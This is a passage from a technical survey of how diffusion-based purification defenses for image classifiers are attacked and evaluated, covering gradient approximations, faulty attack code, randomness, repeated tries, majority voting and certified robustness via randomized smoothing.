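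Thermometer encoding turns each color value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Attack images made on a different model had already reduced that to 67%, which is another case of the second warning sign, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50% on the same test, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with an attack that the encoding had weakened.

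BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9% because the attacker no longer had to differentiate the generative model. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

The two remaining papers used adversarial training or a variant of it, and Athalye and colleagues could not show that either defense was less robust than claimed. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the variant kept 15% at about half that budget.

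Athalye and colleagues draw several rules for testing from the case study. A defender should try an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is final and with knowledge of how it works. Any later change to the defense calls for a new attack. Limiting the attacker's computing time is not meaningful, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. When a defender runs several attacks, an image should count as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

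### Diffusion purifiers under better gradients

Nie and colleagues followed much of this advice when they tested DiffPure with adjoint gradients as well as BPDA. Lee and Kim asked in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* whether the adjoint gradients were good enough.

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, needs too much memory to run through the full purifier. On a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps, while DiffPure uses about 100. They therefore built a surrogate, a copy of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The attacker backpropagates through the surrogate, uses the gradients to alter the image, and then tests the image on the full purifier. The gradients are exact for the surrogate, but only approximate for DiffPure because the two processes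 are similar rather than identical.

Lee and Kim tested five defenses on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They attacked the diffusion purifiers with 200 steps of projected gradient descent and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. "Direct" in the table means backpropagation through the defense or, where memory ran out, through a surrogate.

| Defense | Earlier gradient method | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with direct gradients |
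|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Noise, then score (Yoon and colleagues) | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | 49.28% |

GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers each denoising step toward the input image. DISCO predicts clean color values with a network, and SODEF uses a differential equation designed to make inputs settle at stable points that the classifier can label correctly. Neither uses diffusion. The classifier underneath SODEF reached 53.69% on its own. SODEF appeared to raise this by four points when the attack used adjoint gradients, but an attack with direct gradients showed that it lowered the result by more than four points.

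The adjoint method is exact in theory, but it has to reconstruct the intermediate images with a numerical solver while it computes the gradient. The solver makes a small error at each finite step, so the result can be the gradient of a slightly different path from the one the image took. Lee and Kim identify this dependence on the solver as the method's weakness.

BPDA probably failed for a different reason. A diffusion purifier rebuilds each pixel using its surroundings, so changing one input pixel changes many output pixels. The true gradient adds up all these effects, whereas BPDA with an identity stand-in counts only the effect of each input pixel on the matching output pixel. An attacker can therefore use it to find changes that would fool the classifier, but not to work out which changes will survive purification. This limitation mattered less against PixelDefend, which keeps every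 color value within 16 steps of the input.

GDMP is the clearest example of how BPDA can mislead a designer. Lee and Kim compared it with and without guidance, the term that keeps the purified image close to the input, and tried two measures of closeness.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Direct gradients, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
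| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance by structural similarity raises clean accuracy by six points and, when measured with BPDA, lowers robustness by only about one point, so a designer relying on BPDA would choose it. Measured with the better gradients, however, it lowers robustness by more than 31 points, probably because an attacked input contains the attack and a purifier that stays close to the input tends to restore the attack too.

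The choice of attack algorithm also mattered. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy only to 63.60%, while projected gradient descent with EOT reduced it to 46.84%. With adjoint gradients, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 70.6% in Nie and colleagues' test, compared with 74.38% for projected gradient descent. Correcting only the gradients or only the algorithm would therefore still have left measured accuracy above 60%.

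Lee and Kim also combined purification with adversarially trained classifiers, a test in which PixelDefend had done badly. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% by itself, 58.24% behind a purifier with moderate noise and 52.97% behind one with twice as many noising steps. For another classifier, the corresponding figures were 55.32%, 54.02% and 51.52%. Nie and colleagues had found that such combinations improved robustness, but their test relied on adjoint gradients.

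These results refute the strong version of the third premise, but DiffPure still provides some robustness. Its 46.84% is close to what the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues achieved, even though the classifier behind DiffPure had no adversarial training. Lee and Kim think purification is worth improving, and they propose a version with eight rounds of purification, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. They report that it reached 88.40% under BPDA with EOT and 55.82% under their own stronger attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison reached 66.01%. On ImageNet, their purifier reached 42.15%, compared with at most 39.11% for the adversarially trained networks they listed.

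They advise other testers to use projected gradient descent with EOT and to backpropagate through the whole defense if there is enough memory. If there isn't, they recommend using a surrogate instead of the adjoint method. They note that this advice mostly follows a 2022 paper, led by Francesco Croce, on testing defenses that adapt to each input.

### Faults in the attack code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients without the memory problem. It stores only the image at each denoising step. During the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time from the stored image, differentiates it and frees the memory. This adds roughly one extra run of the purifier. Several groups had already attacked diffusion purifiers this way when *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined the implementations and identified five problems.

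Most tests averaged the gradient over too few random runs. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each number of runs and measured how much the results differed. The spread fell steeply as the number of runs grew and leveled off at about 64. Earlier attacks had typically used 10 to 20 runs, which gives a usable but noisy gradient direction.

A rounding error did more damage to the gradient. A widely used software library for stochastic differential equations converts the starting time to its own number format. If the recomputation for the gradient keeps the original format, it calls the score network at slightly different times from the first run, and the differences accumulate. At DiffPure's standard setting for CIFAR-10, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. Kassis and colleagues infer that several earlier attacks probably had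 this fault, because they likely used the same library.

The recomputation can go wrong in two other ways. Some purifiers use random numbers in their guidance, so the second pass must reuse the ones from the first. This problem is negligible in plain DiffPure, where the noise cancels out of the gradient. With guidance, the input also affects the output through a second route, because each denoising step compares the current image with the input. This comparison often takes the form of a gradient, so the attacker needs a gradient of a gradient, which standard software leaves out by default. For GDMP, the resulting error was far larger than the correct gradient.

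The last fault was in the code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The code ran the purifier forward in short steps but computed gradients as if the steps were long, so it applied them to the wrong intermediate images. Lee and Kim's surrogate uses the long steps for both the forward pass and the gradients.

A bug of this kind makes a defense look stronger than it is. Researchers testing their own purifier have little reason to suspect a bug when an attack fails, and people who write new attacks may benefit from one, since a faulty standard attack is easy to beat. DiffAttack, another attack made for diffusion purifiers, had reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%, compared with 70.64% for AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. With corrected gradients, AutoAttack reduced it to 48.05%, so most of DiffAttack's apparent advantage came from the poor gradients AutoAttack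 had been using.

Kassis and colleagues' attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% on 256 test images under the usual protocol, in which the tester purifies the finished attack image once and checks the label. They used 10 attack steps and 128 random runs per step. An earlier attack that also used checkpointing had left DiffPure with 62.11% accuracy, so the corrections lowered it by about 14 more points. Kassis and colleagues' attack reduced GDMP's accuracy to 19.53%.

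On DiffPure, however, exact gradients gained little or nothing over Lee and Kim's surrogate. Kassis and colleagues report 48.28% for the surrogate, and Lee and Kim report 46.84%. With 256 images the standard error is about three points, so these differences are too small to mean much. On GDMP the gain was about five points, which Kassis and colleagues attribute largely to the guidance gradients. They also found a gain of about four points on DiffPure when ten purified copies voted on the label. A careful approximation can thus come close to the exact gradient and do much better than a careless implementation of it.

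MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker can affect the output only through that guidance. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues argue that the original tests had no meaningful gradients because the software had dropped the guidance terms. After they restored these terms, accuracy was 25.78%, even when the label was decided by a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

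### Testing purifiers in 2026

By 2026, designers of a new purifier knew what a convincing test required. The attack should compute gradients through the purifier or a close copy of it, average over enough random runs, and adapt to whatever is new in the defense. The main result should be the lowest accuracy under any attack. Two purifiers published early that year meet this standard to different degrees.

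*NADD* adds much more noise than DiffPure and compensates by pulling the image toward the input while it removes the noise. It aims for a random point a short distance from the input, which should keep the purifier from copying the attack. The pull stops before denoising ends. When it continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attack, much as Lee and Kim had found with guidance in GDMP.

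The designers make a reasonable case that their results do not depend on gradient obfuscation. Their diffusion model needs fewer than 38 time steps, few enough to backpropagate through the entire process. They attacked it on 512 images using projected gradient descent with 20 random runs per step, and also with AutoAttack. Their model also purifies an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier.

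On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *NADD* reports 85.24% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under projected gradient descent with EOT. The 26-point range is further evidence that accuracy under BPDA is a poor measure of a diffusion purifier's robustness. The paper also claims an advantage over adversarial training under AutoAttack, where the best comparable network reached 63.38%. But that comparison favors the purifier, because projected gradient descent with EOT lowers its accuracy further than AutoAttack does, while the adversarially trained network kept 66.01% under projected gradient descent. When each defense is judged by its lowest accuracy, adversarial training leads by 63.38% to 59.52%.

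The ImageNet record has a similar problem. *NADD* labels its 44.23% an AutoAttack result and compares it with 42.15% for the previous best purifier, but Lee and Kim obtained that lower figure with projected gradient descent and EOT. On CIFAR-10, the new defense's accuracy was more than 11 points higher under AutoAttack than under that attack. Either the label is wrong or the comparison favors the newer method, whose lead could disappear if both were tested with the same attack.

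The designers leave attacks tailored to their noise amplification and correction steps to future work. Under the 2018 rules, a defense paper should already include an attempt at such an attack. A tailored attack might, for example, search for changes that the pull toward the input preserves. It might also need more than 20 random runs per step, because gradients for DiffPure, which is less noisy, kept improving up to about 64 runs.

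*PurSAMERE* takes the opposite approach to randomness. Its designers argue that a purifier should be deterministic, so that its measured robustness cannot depend on random draws hidden from the attacker. The method looks for a nearby image that minimizes the expected reconstruction error:

$$R_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_z \left\| z - \hat z_\theta(x + \sigma z) \right\|^2$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $\hat z_\theta$ is the score network's estimate of the noise, which equals the network's output times $-\sigma$. $R_\sigma$ therefore measures how far off the estimate is. For an exact score function $s$ and small $\sigma$, the designers show that

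$$R_\sigma(x) \approx d + \sigma^2\left(\|s(x)\|_2^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x s(x)\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of color values. The first term in the parentheses is smallest where the score is zero. The second is low where the log density curves downward, as it does at a peak. Minimizing both favors true peaks over the other points at which Yoon and colleagues' purifier might stop. The method works through 232 noise levels, from strong to weak, and keeps the result within a fixed Euclidean distance of the input. It also prefers images whose neighbors have low error too, to avoid false minima caused by mistakes in the score network. The expectation is an average over four noise samples, which the designers fix in advance and assume the attacker knows.

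*PurSAMERE* reports 85.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.08% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The attack used BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier's gradient, on the grounds that the purifier involves iterative optimization and projection steps and is not readily differentiable. A second test used 200 steps to make up for the approximate gradients, and accuracy on 1,000 images was 67.9%. But extra steps cannot correct a gradient that consistently points in the wrong direction. The same kind of attack overestimated GDMP's robust accuracy by about 51 percentage points and DISCO's by 47.

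Raising the maximum distance between the purified image and the input from 2 to 3 increased accuracy under BPDA from 48.17% to 69.08%. It slightly reduced accuracy against an attacker who ignored the purifier, from 87.88% to 84.17%. The larger distance may remove more of an adaptive attack, as intended, but it also weakens BPDA by making $f(x) \approx x$ a worse approximation. The reported tests cannot separate these two explanations for the higher accuracy under BPDA.

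The comparison with other purifiers is also uncertain. *PurSAMERE* lists DiffPure at 42.2% under BPDA with 200 steps and EOT, a figure taken from another paper, but Lee and Kim measured 81.45% for DiffPure under BPDA with EOT. The gap of almost 40 points suggests that the 42.2% came from a stronger attack, probably one that used gradients through the purifier, and that PurSAMERE was not tested against the same attack.

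Determinism removes one source of unreliable gradients, but a long chain of optimization steps is another, and that is what had protected PixelDefend. A stronger attack would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Projections have usable derivatives almost everywhere, so an attacker could backpropagate through the 232 steps with checkpointing, or could build a surrogate with fewer noise levels. Until someone runs such an attack, 67.9% is only a loose upper bound on the method's robust accuracy.

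## Randomness, repeated tries and guarantees

Even an attacker with correct gradients hasn't seen the random numbers that the purifier will use on the finished image. DiffPure did much worse under attack when Nie and colleagues made its reverse process deterministic, so part of its measured robustness seems to depend on which random numbers it happens to draw. Researchers have since estimated the size of that part by giving the attacker the random numbers.

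### Attacks that know the draw

Let $\xi$ stand for all the random numbers in one purification, including the noise added at the start and the noise in each denoising step. For any single $\xi$, the purifier is an ordinary deterministic function $f_\xi$. Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, split the measured robustness of a random purifier $f$ into two terms:

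$$\mathrm{Robust}[f] = \mathrm{Robust}[f_{\xi_{\text{test}}}] + \mathrm{Residual}[\xi_{\text{test}}, \xi_{\text{attack}}]$$

The first term is the accuracy that remains when the attacker computes gradients with the same draw the test will use. The residual is the accuracy the purifier gains because the attacker has to use other draws. The equation holds by definition, so only the sizes of the terms are informative.

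To measure them, Liu Yuezhang and Wei reset the random seed at every noising and denoising step, which gave the attack and the test identical noise. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images they ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent with full gradients at 8/255. On ImageNet, where full gradients would have taken too long, they used BPDA on 200 images at 4/255.

| Images | Attack | Draw unknown | Draw unknown, with EOT | Draw known |
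|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

When the attacker knows the random draw, the defense's accuracy under attack falls by 48 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on ImageNet, compared with an attack that doesn't know it. The size of this gap depends on the strength of the attack that doesn't know the draw. If that attack uses EOT over 15 draws, the CIFAR-10 gap shrinks to about 36 points, and a stronger attack would shrink it further. The ImageNet accuracy measured with a known draw is probably too high, because BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers even when nothing is random.

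Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same kind of test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, and gave the attacker the random numbers in stages. They compared two purifiers that both begin by adding noise. One also adds noise at every denoising step, while the other denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the deterministic purifier lost almost all of its robustness, while the other kept much of its own. The other purifier lost that remaining robustness only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising.

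This result is hard to reconcile with the usual account of DiffPure, in which the initial noise protects the classifier by overwhelming the attack. Under that account, the two purifiers should have done about equally well. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly avoid the most effective attack directions and are poor at removing an attack along one of those directions.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave DiffPure the same noise on every run and measured 67% robust accuracy, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and alternating among three matched the random version. They inferred that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising and would remain without randomness.

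This result deserves less weight for two reasons. The 88% is far above the 70.6% that Nie and colleagues had already measured, so the attack was probably weak. Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its reverse process draws new noise at every step. If their fixed seed left that later noise random, they tested the same case as Liu and colleagues, who also found that much of the robustness survives.

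### Why averaging over draws is not enough

Liu Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT, which was meant to deal with randomness, is a transfer attack, like one built on a substitute network. The attacker optimizes against the average of many purifiers $f_\xi$, but the test uses a single purifier with a new $\xi$. Better averaging gives a more accurate gradient only for the average purifier, which the test never uses.

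The draw matters this much because changing the random numbers produced about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as changing the input within the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, attacks built for one fixed draw left 23.7% accuracy when tested on that same draw, but 77.4% when tested on a different one.

Liu Yuezhang and Wei also compared the directions of the attacks. The changes that projected gradient descent found for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. The change that EOT found had a correlation of 0.17 with the change found for a known draw, which is the best available estimate of the optimal direction.

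A simple geometric model can explain the effect of this mismatch. In this model, the successful attacks around an image form a cap on the sphere of all changes of a given length. A change succeeds if its component along the cap's central direction exceeds a threshold. At a correlation of 0.17, only about a sixth of the change's length points in that direction, so it would have to be about six times as long as the best change to have the same effect. In a test on 1,000 images, rotating random changes toward an adversarial direction usually made accuracy drop abruptly, as expected if the cap has a sharp edge. Real attacks do somewhat better than the model predicts, partly because the decision boundary is not flat.

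The low correlation does not mean that EOT was badly tuned. If $u_\xi$ is the best direction for draw $\xi$, scaled to length one, the direction with the highest average correlation with all of them is their mean, and it achieves

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_\xi]\right\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\xi'}\left[u_\xi \cdot u_{\xi'}\right]} \approx \sqrt{0.082} \approx 0.29$$

Even perfect averaging could raise the correlation only from 0.17 to about 0.29. Most of the mismatch comes from different draws having different weaknesses.

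### Does the attacker need to know the draw?

A defender can object that a real attacker does not know the draw, and that the standard definition of white-box access excludes it. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely draws. Change A fools it only under the first draw, and change B only under the second. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, so robust accuracy with the draw fixed is zero. An attacker who has to commit to one change succeeds only half the time, even with perfect gradients. In general,

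$$\max_\delta \Pr_\xi\left[\delta \text{ fools } f_\xi\right] \;\le\; \Pr_\xi\left[\text{some } \delta \text{ fools } f_\xi\right]$$

where every $\delta$ is within the budget. The left side describes an attacker who does not know the draw, and the right side one who does.

Liu Yuezhang and Wei describe the entire residual as gradient masking, which seems too strong. Some of it comes from imperfect attacks and would disappear with better ones. The rest is a real disadvantage for an attacker who gets only one try, so the 23.7% is not DiffPure's robust accuracy under the usual rules. It is still a good measure of what the purifier can do when nothing is hidden from the attacker.

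Computers usually generate random numbers from a seed, however, and Liu and colleagues note that an attacker who learns the seed or the generator's starting state can reproduce the draw. A defender could reduce this risk with a secure generator.

Adding more randomness has its own drawback. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) finds that most defenses that transform inputs at random don't have enough randomness to stop even projected gradient descent. It also describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance (the model giving the same answer whatever the random transformation). Designers want invariance because it keeps accuracy high on clean images. But the more similarly the transformations affect the classifier, the less it hinders an attacker not to know which one comes next.

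### Repeated tries

The attacker in the two-draw example can keep submitting the image with change A. The chance that the first draw never comes up in ten tries is less than 0.1%. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients at this stage and only has to see whether the image got through.

If one purification fails with chance $q$, at least one of $N$ independent purifications fails with chance

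$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If a defense fails on an image with probability $q = 0.1$ on each try, it has a 0.65 probability of failing at least once in ten independent tries.

The defender can respond with a majority vote, purifying each submission several times and returning the most common label. With an odd number $K$ of copies, and if all the wrong copies agree on the same wrong label, the vote fails with chance

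$$\sum_{k > K/2} \binom{K}{k} q^k (1-q)^{K-k}$$

| Chance that one purification fails | At least one failure in ten tries | One vote of eleven fails | At least one of ten votes fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | >0.999 | 0.75 | >0.999 |

Voting works very well when each purification is already reliable. Above $q = 0.5$ it helps the attacker, because errors are then the more common outcome and voting makes the more common outcome more certain. (If the errors scatter over several labels, the correct label can still win with less than half the votes.) At $q = 0.4$ voting helps against a single submission but does little against ten. It also multiplies the computation for an already slow defense by the number of copies.

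Another option is to use the same random numbers every time, so that repeating an image never changes the answer. Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defenses for this reason, and because they are easier to test. But the attacker then faces one fixed function, so an image that gets through once will always get through. Deriving the random numbers from the image would also make exact repeats give the same answer, but an attacker could get new numbers by slightly changing a single pixel.

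The risk from repeated tries depends on the application. A login page can block a user after a few failures, but a spammer can often keep trying from new accounts, and a person who wants a chat model to answer a forbidden request can usually ask again.

### Measuring the worst of several draws

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, built repeated tries into the test. They purify each attacked image $N$ times, usually ten, and count it as robust only if every copy gets the right label. With $S$ images, and with $A_i^{(j)} = 1$ if purification $i$ of image $j$ leads to an error, worst-case robustness is

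$$1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \max_{i \le N} A_i^{(j)}$$

Repetition lowers this number even without an attacker. On 512 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure was right on 90.98% of individual purifications, but it was right on all ten for only 76.56% of the images. For GDMP, the guided purifier, the figures were 93.26% and 83.79%. A worst-case result under attack should be compared with the clean all-ten figure, since repetition alone causes part of the drop from ordinary clean accuracy.

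The averages also show that DiffPure fails often on some images and almost never on others. If every image had the same 9% chance of failing on each draw, only about 39% would survive ten draws, but about twice that share did. A test with one draw per image can estimate the average failure rate but not how failures are spread across images, so it can't be used to predict how much repeated tries will help an attacker.

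Under attack, the uncertain cases become much more common. With a budget of 8/255, 46.3% of the images fooled DiffPure on some draws but not on others. Wang and colleagues calculate that a test with one draw overestimates robustness to ten tries by 17.9 points.

### Choosing which draws to attack

Wang and colleagues also argue that EOT fails when draws have different weaknesses. In the two-draw example, the gradients for changes A and B may point in different directions, and following their average may produce a change that fools neither draw. Using A alone would work half the time. They prove that, for two groups of draws, an attack on the average does worse than an attack on one group alone if the best changes for the groups are far enough apart.

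Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore looks for the largest group of draws that a single change can defeat. Each step works as follows:

1. Purify the current image with ten new draws. Record the classifier's loss $L_i$ on each purified copy and the gradient $g_i$ of that loss with respect to the copy.
2. Find one change $\Delta$ to the purified copies that would defeat as many of them as possible, using the approximation that it raises each loss to $L_i + \Delta \cdot g_i$.
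3. Give each draw a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the more vulnerable it would be to that shared change.
4. Average the gradients with these weights, carry the result back through one representative purification, and update the image.

The last step saves time, since backpropagating through the purifier is the slowest part of the attack. Using all ten purifications instead lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 points and took about ten times as long. Skipping the purifier's gradient, as BPDA does, made the attack 27 points weaker.

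On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 52.73% average accuracy and 31.05% worst-case robustness against projected gradient descent with EOT. DiffHammer reduced these to 42.54% and 22.66%. It also reduced GDMP's worst-case robustness from 36.91% to 27.54%. DiffHammer usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps, while several other attacks did not reach that level in 150 steps.

One comparison supports the view of EOT as a transfer attack. A method that randomly alters the input during the attack, designed to help attacks transfer between networks, reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 45.64%. It did better than plain EOT and almost as well as DiffHammer. Another transfer method, which tries to reduce the variance of the gradients, did not help. It left accuracy at 59.12%, perhaps because it gave weight to draws that the attack could not defeat.

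Wang and colleagues also put purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. One of these classifiers had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. Behind DiffPure, it averaged 53.65% under DiffHammer, and 35.55% of the images were classified correctly in all ten draws. Because the classifier alone is deterministic, adding a purifier gives an attacker new chances to succeed by retrying the same image.

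### Worst case and majority vote under corrected gradients

DiffHammer's code contained the gradient fault described earlier, so its results still overstated robustness. Kassis and colleagues repeated the attacks with their corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using ten draws for each test. They measured worst-case robustness and accuracy under a majority vote.

| Purifier | Attack | Worst-case robustness | Accuracy under majority vote |
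|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, full gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer, full gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack, full gradients | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer, full gradients | 7.81% | 25.39% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight draws, AutoAttack left worst-case robustness between 12.11% and 21.09%, and accuracy under a vote between 29.69% and 32.83%.

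Unlike Wang and colleagues, Kassis and colleagues see no need for a special attack. They argue that an accurate gradient through the purifier can already steer its random outputs toward errors, so sorting the draws adds nothing and may hinder the attack. The table partly supports them. Under a majority vote on GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than AutoAttack. But on DiffPure, it lowered worst-case robustness by seven points (18 images) more than AutoAttack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, though chance alone would not often produce a gap that large. DiffHammer may give up on some draws to defeat others, so it suits an attacker who needs a single success better than an attacker who must defeat a majority of them.

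The worst-case figures assume a very persistent attacker. The attack tests ten new random draws at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so an image can face up to 1,000 draws before it counts as robust. An attacker who prepares the image on a private copy of the system must still submit it to the real one, where an error caused by a lucky draw may not recur. The 17.19% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can query the real system throughout the attack, rather than one who gets only ten tries at the end.

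In another test, the attacker finishes the image first, and the tester then purifies it 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any of the results is misclassified. Kassis and colleagues, who credit this protocol to Liu and colleagues, measured accuracy under attack of 30.86% for DiffPure and 10.55% for GDMP with a smaller classifier. DiffPure's accuracy is about 17 points lower than with a single purification, so repetition still helps an attacker who cannot select an image because it happened to succeed in one random purification.

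Majority voting necessarily recovers some of the accuracy lost to repeated tries, because an attacker who wins the vote has also fooled at least one copy. It is less clear that voting improves on a single purification, since DiffPure scored 39.45% with a vote and 48.05% with one draw. These figures are not directly comparable, because the attack on the vote ran for up to 100 steps instead of 10 and could stop whenever it succeeded. Still, voting cannot correct images that are misclassified on more than half of the draws, and a strong attack produces many of them.

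### An attack that survives the vote

To defeat a vote, an attacker needs a change that works under most draws. Changes to individual pixels are poorly suited to this because the purifier's noise, which also acts on individual pixels, can hide such changes. Kassis and colleagues therefore used low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across neighboring pixels. They adapted a method that two of them had developed for removing image watermarks.

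The attack passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere and would spoil the image before it changed the label. Here each pixel has its own weights, and the attack learns them together with a direct change $\delta$. If $F$ is the chain of filters, it solves

$$\min_{F,\,\delta} \; \ell\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) + c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x, F(x+\delta)\big) - 0.05,\; 0\big\}$$

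The first term falls as the purified image becomes less likely to get its true label $y$. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. When LPIPS exceeds 0.05, the second term pushes the altered image back toward the original. The attack discards any final image still over the limit.

Under a majority vote, no system in the test kept more than 3.13% accuracy, which DiffPure reached on CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 purified copies of each image. Also on CIFAR-10, GDMP kept at most 0.39%, and an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept 0.78%. On ImageNet, with eight copies, DiffPure and GDMP kept between 0% and 0.39%, down from clean accuracies of 72% to 77%.

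These results are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack has no limit on how much a color value can change. How much they mean depends on whether the 0.05 threshold is strict enough to leave the image looking the same. Kassis and colleagues took this threshold from earlier studies and show example images to support it. The experiment shows that a vote is a poor defense when an attack affects most draws in the same way, and that purification can fail against some attacks even though it isn't designed for any particular one. It does not show that purification is worse than using an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier, because they did not report results for that classifier.

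### Guarantees from random noise

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds, but randomness can also provide a lower bound. Randomized smoothing, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. It may return no label if the vote is close.

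The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noise, one around the original image $x$ and one around the altered image $x + \delta$. Suppose a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$ gets the right label. The worst case for the defender is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, which is right on one side and wrong on the other. For a share $p$ of the noise to fall on the right side, the boundary must be at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the attacker moves the image toward the boundary, the share of correct copies is

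$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The distance $R$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is 0.64. No change shorter than $R$ can alter the majority label, whatever gradients the attacker has, because the argument holds for every classifier.

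An ordinary classifier is bad at recognizing images with this much noise, so $p$ would be low. Putting a denoiser in front of it can raise $p$ without retraining the classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues use a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes the resulting guarantees as non-trivial. The defender picks the time $t$ at which the diffusion model expects noise of the right strength, which means $(1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t) = \sigma^2$ if $\sigma$ is on the model's color scale. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one unit, so it does not require the denoiser to return images to the natural region, although better denoising increases $p$.

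The system cannot know $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from samples. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives the following radii:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
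| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |

The majority vote in the CIFAR-10 comparison used ten copies, which certify almost nothing even if they all agree. Certifying the radius of 0.64 takes at least 66 copies, all in agreement. With DiffPure's 100 denoising steps per copy, that would take 6,600 runs of the diffusion network for one image. Using the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step would reduce this to 66 runs, but the result may be blurrier.

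The guarantee also depends on fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that it no longer holds if the system reuses the same noise and the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then optimize against those particular noisy copies. In their experiments, reusing known noise made little practical difference once at least five copies voted. However, fresh noise gives the attacker a new chance with each submission. Even with 100 copies per vote, they found that images near the decision boundary sometimes got the wrong label, so accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted them.

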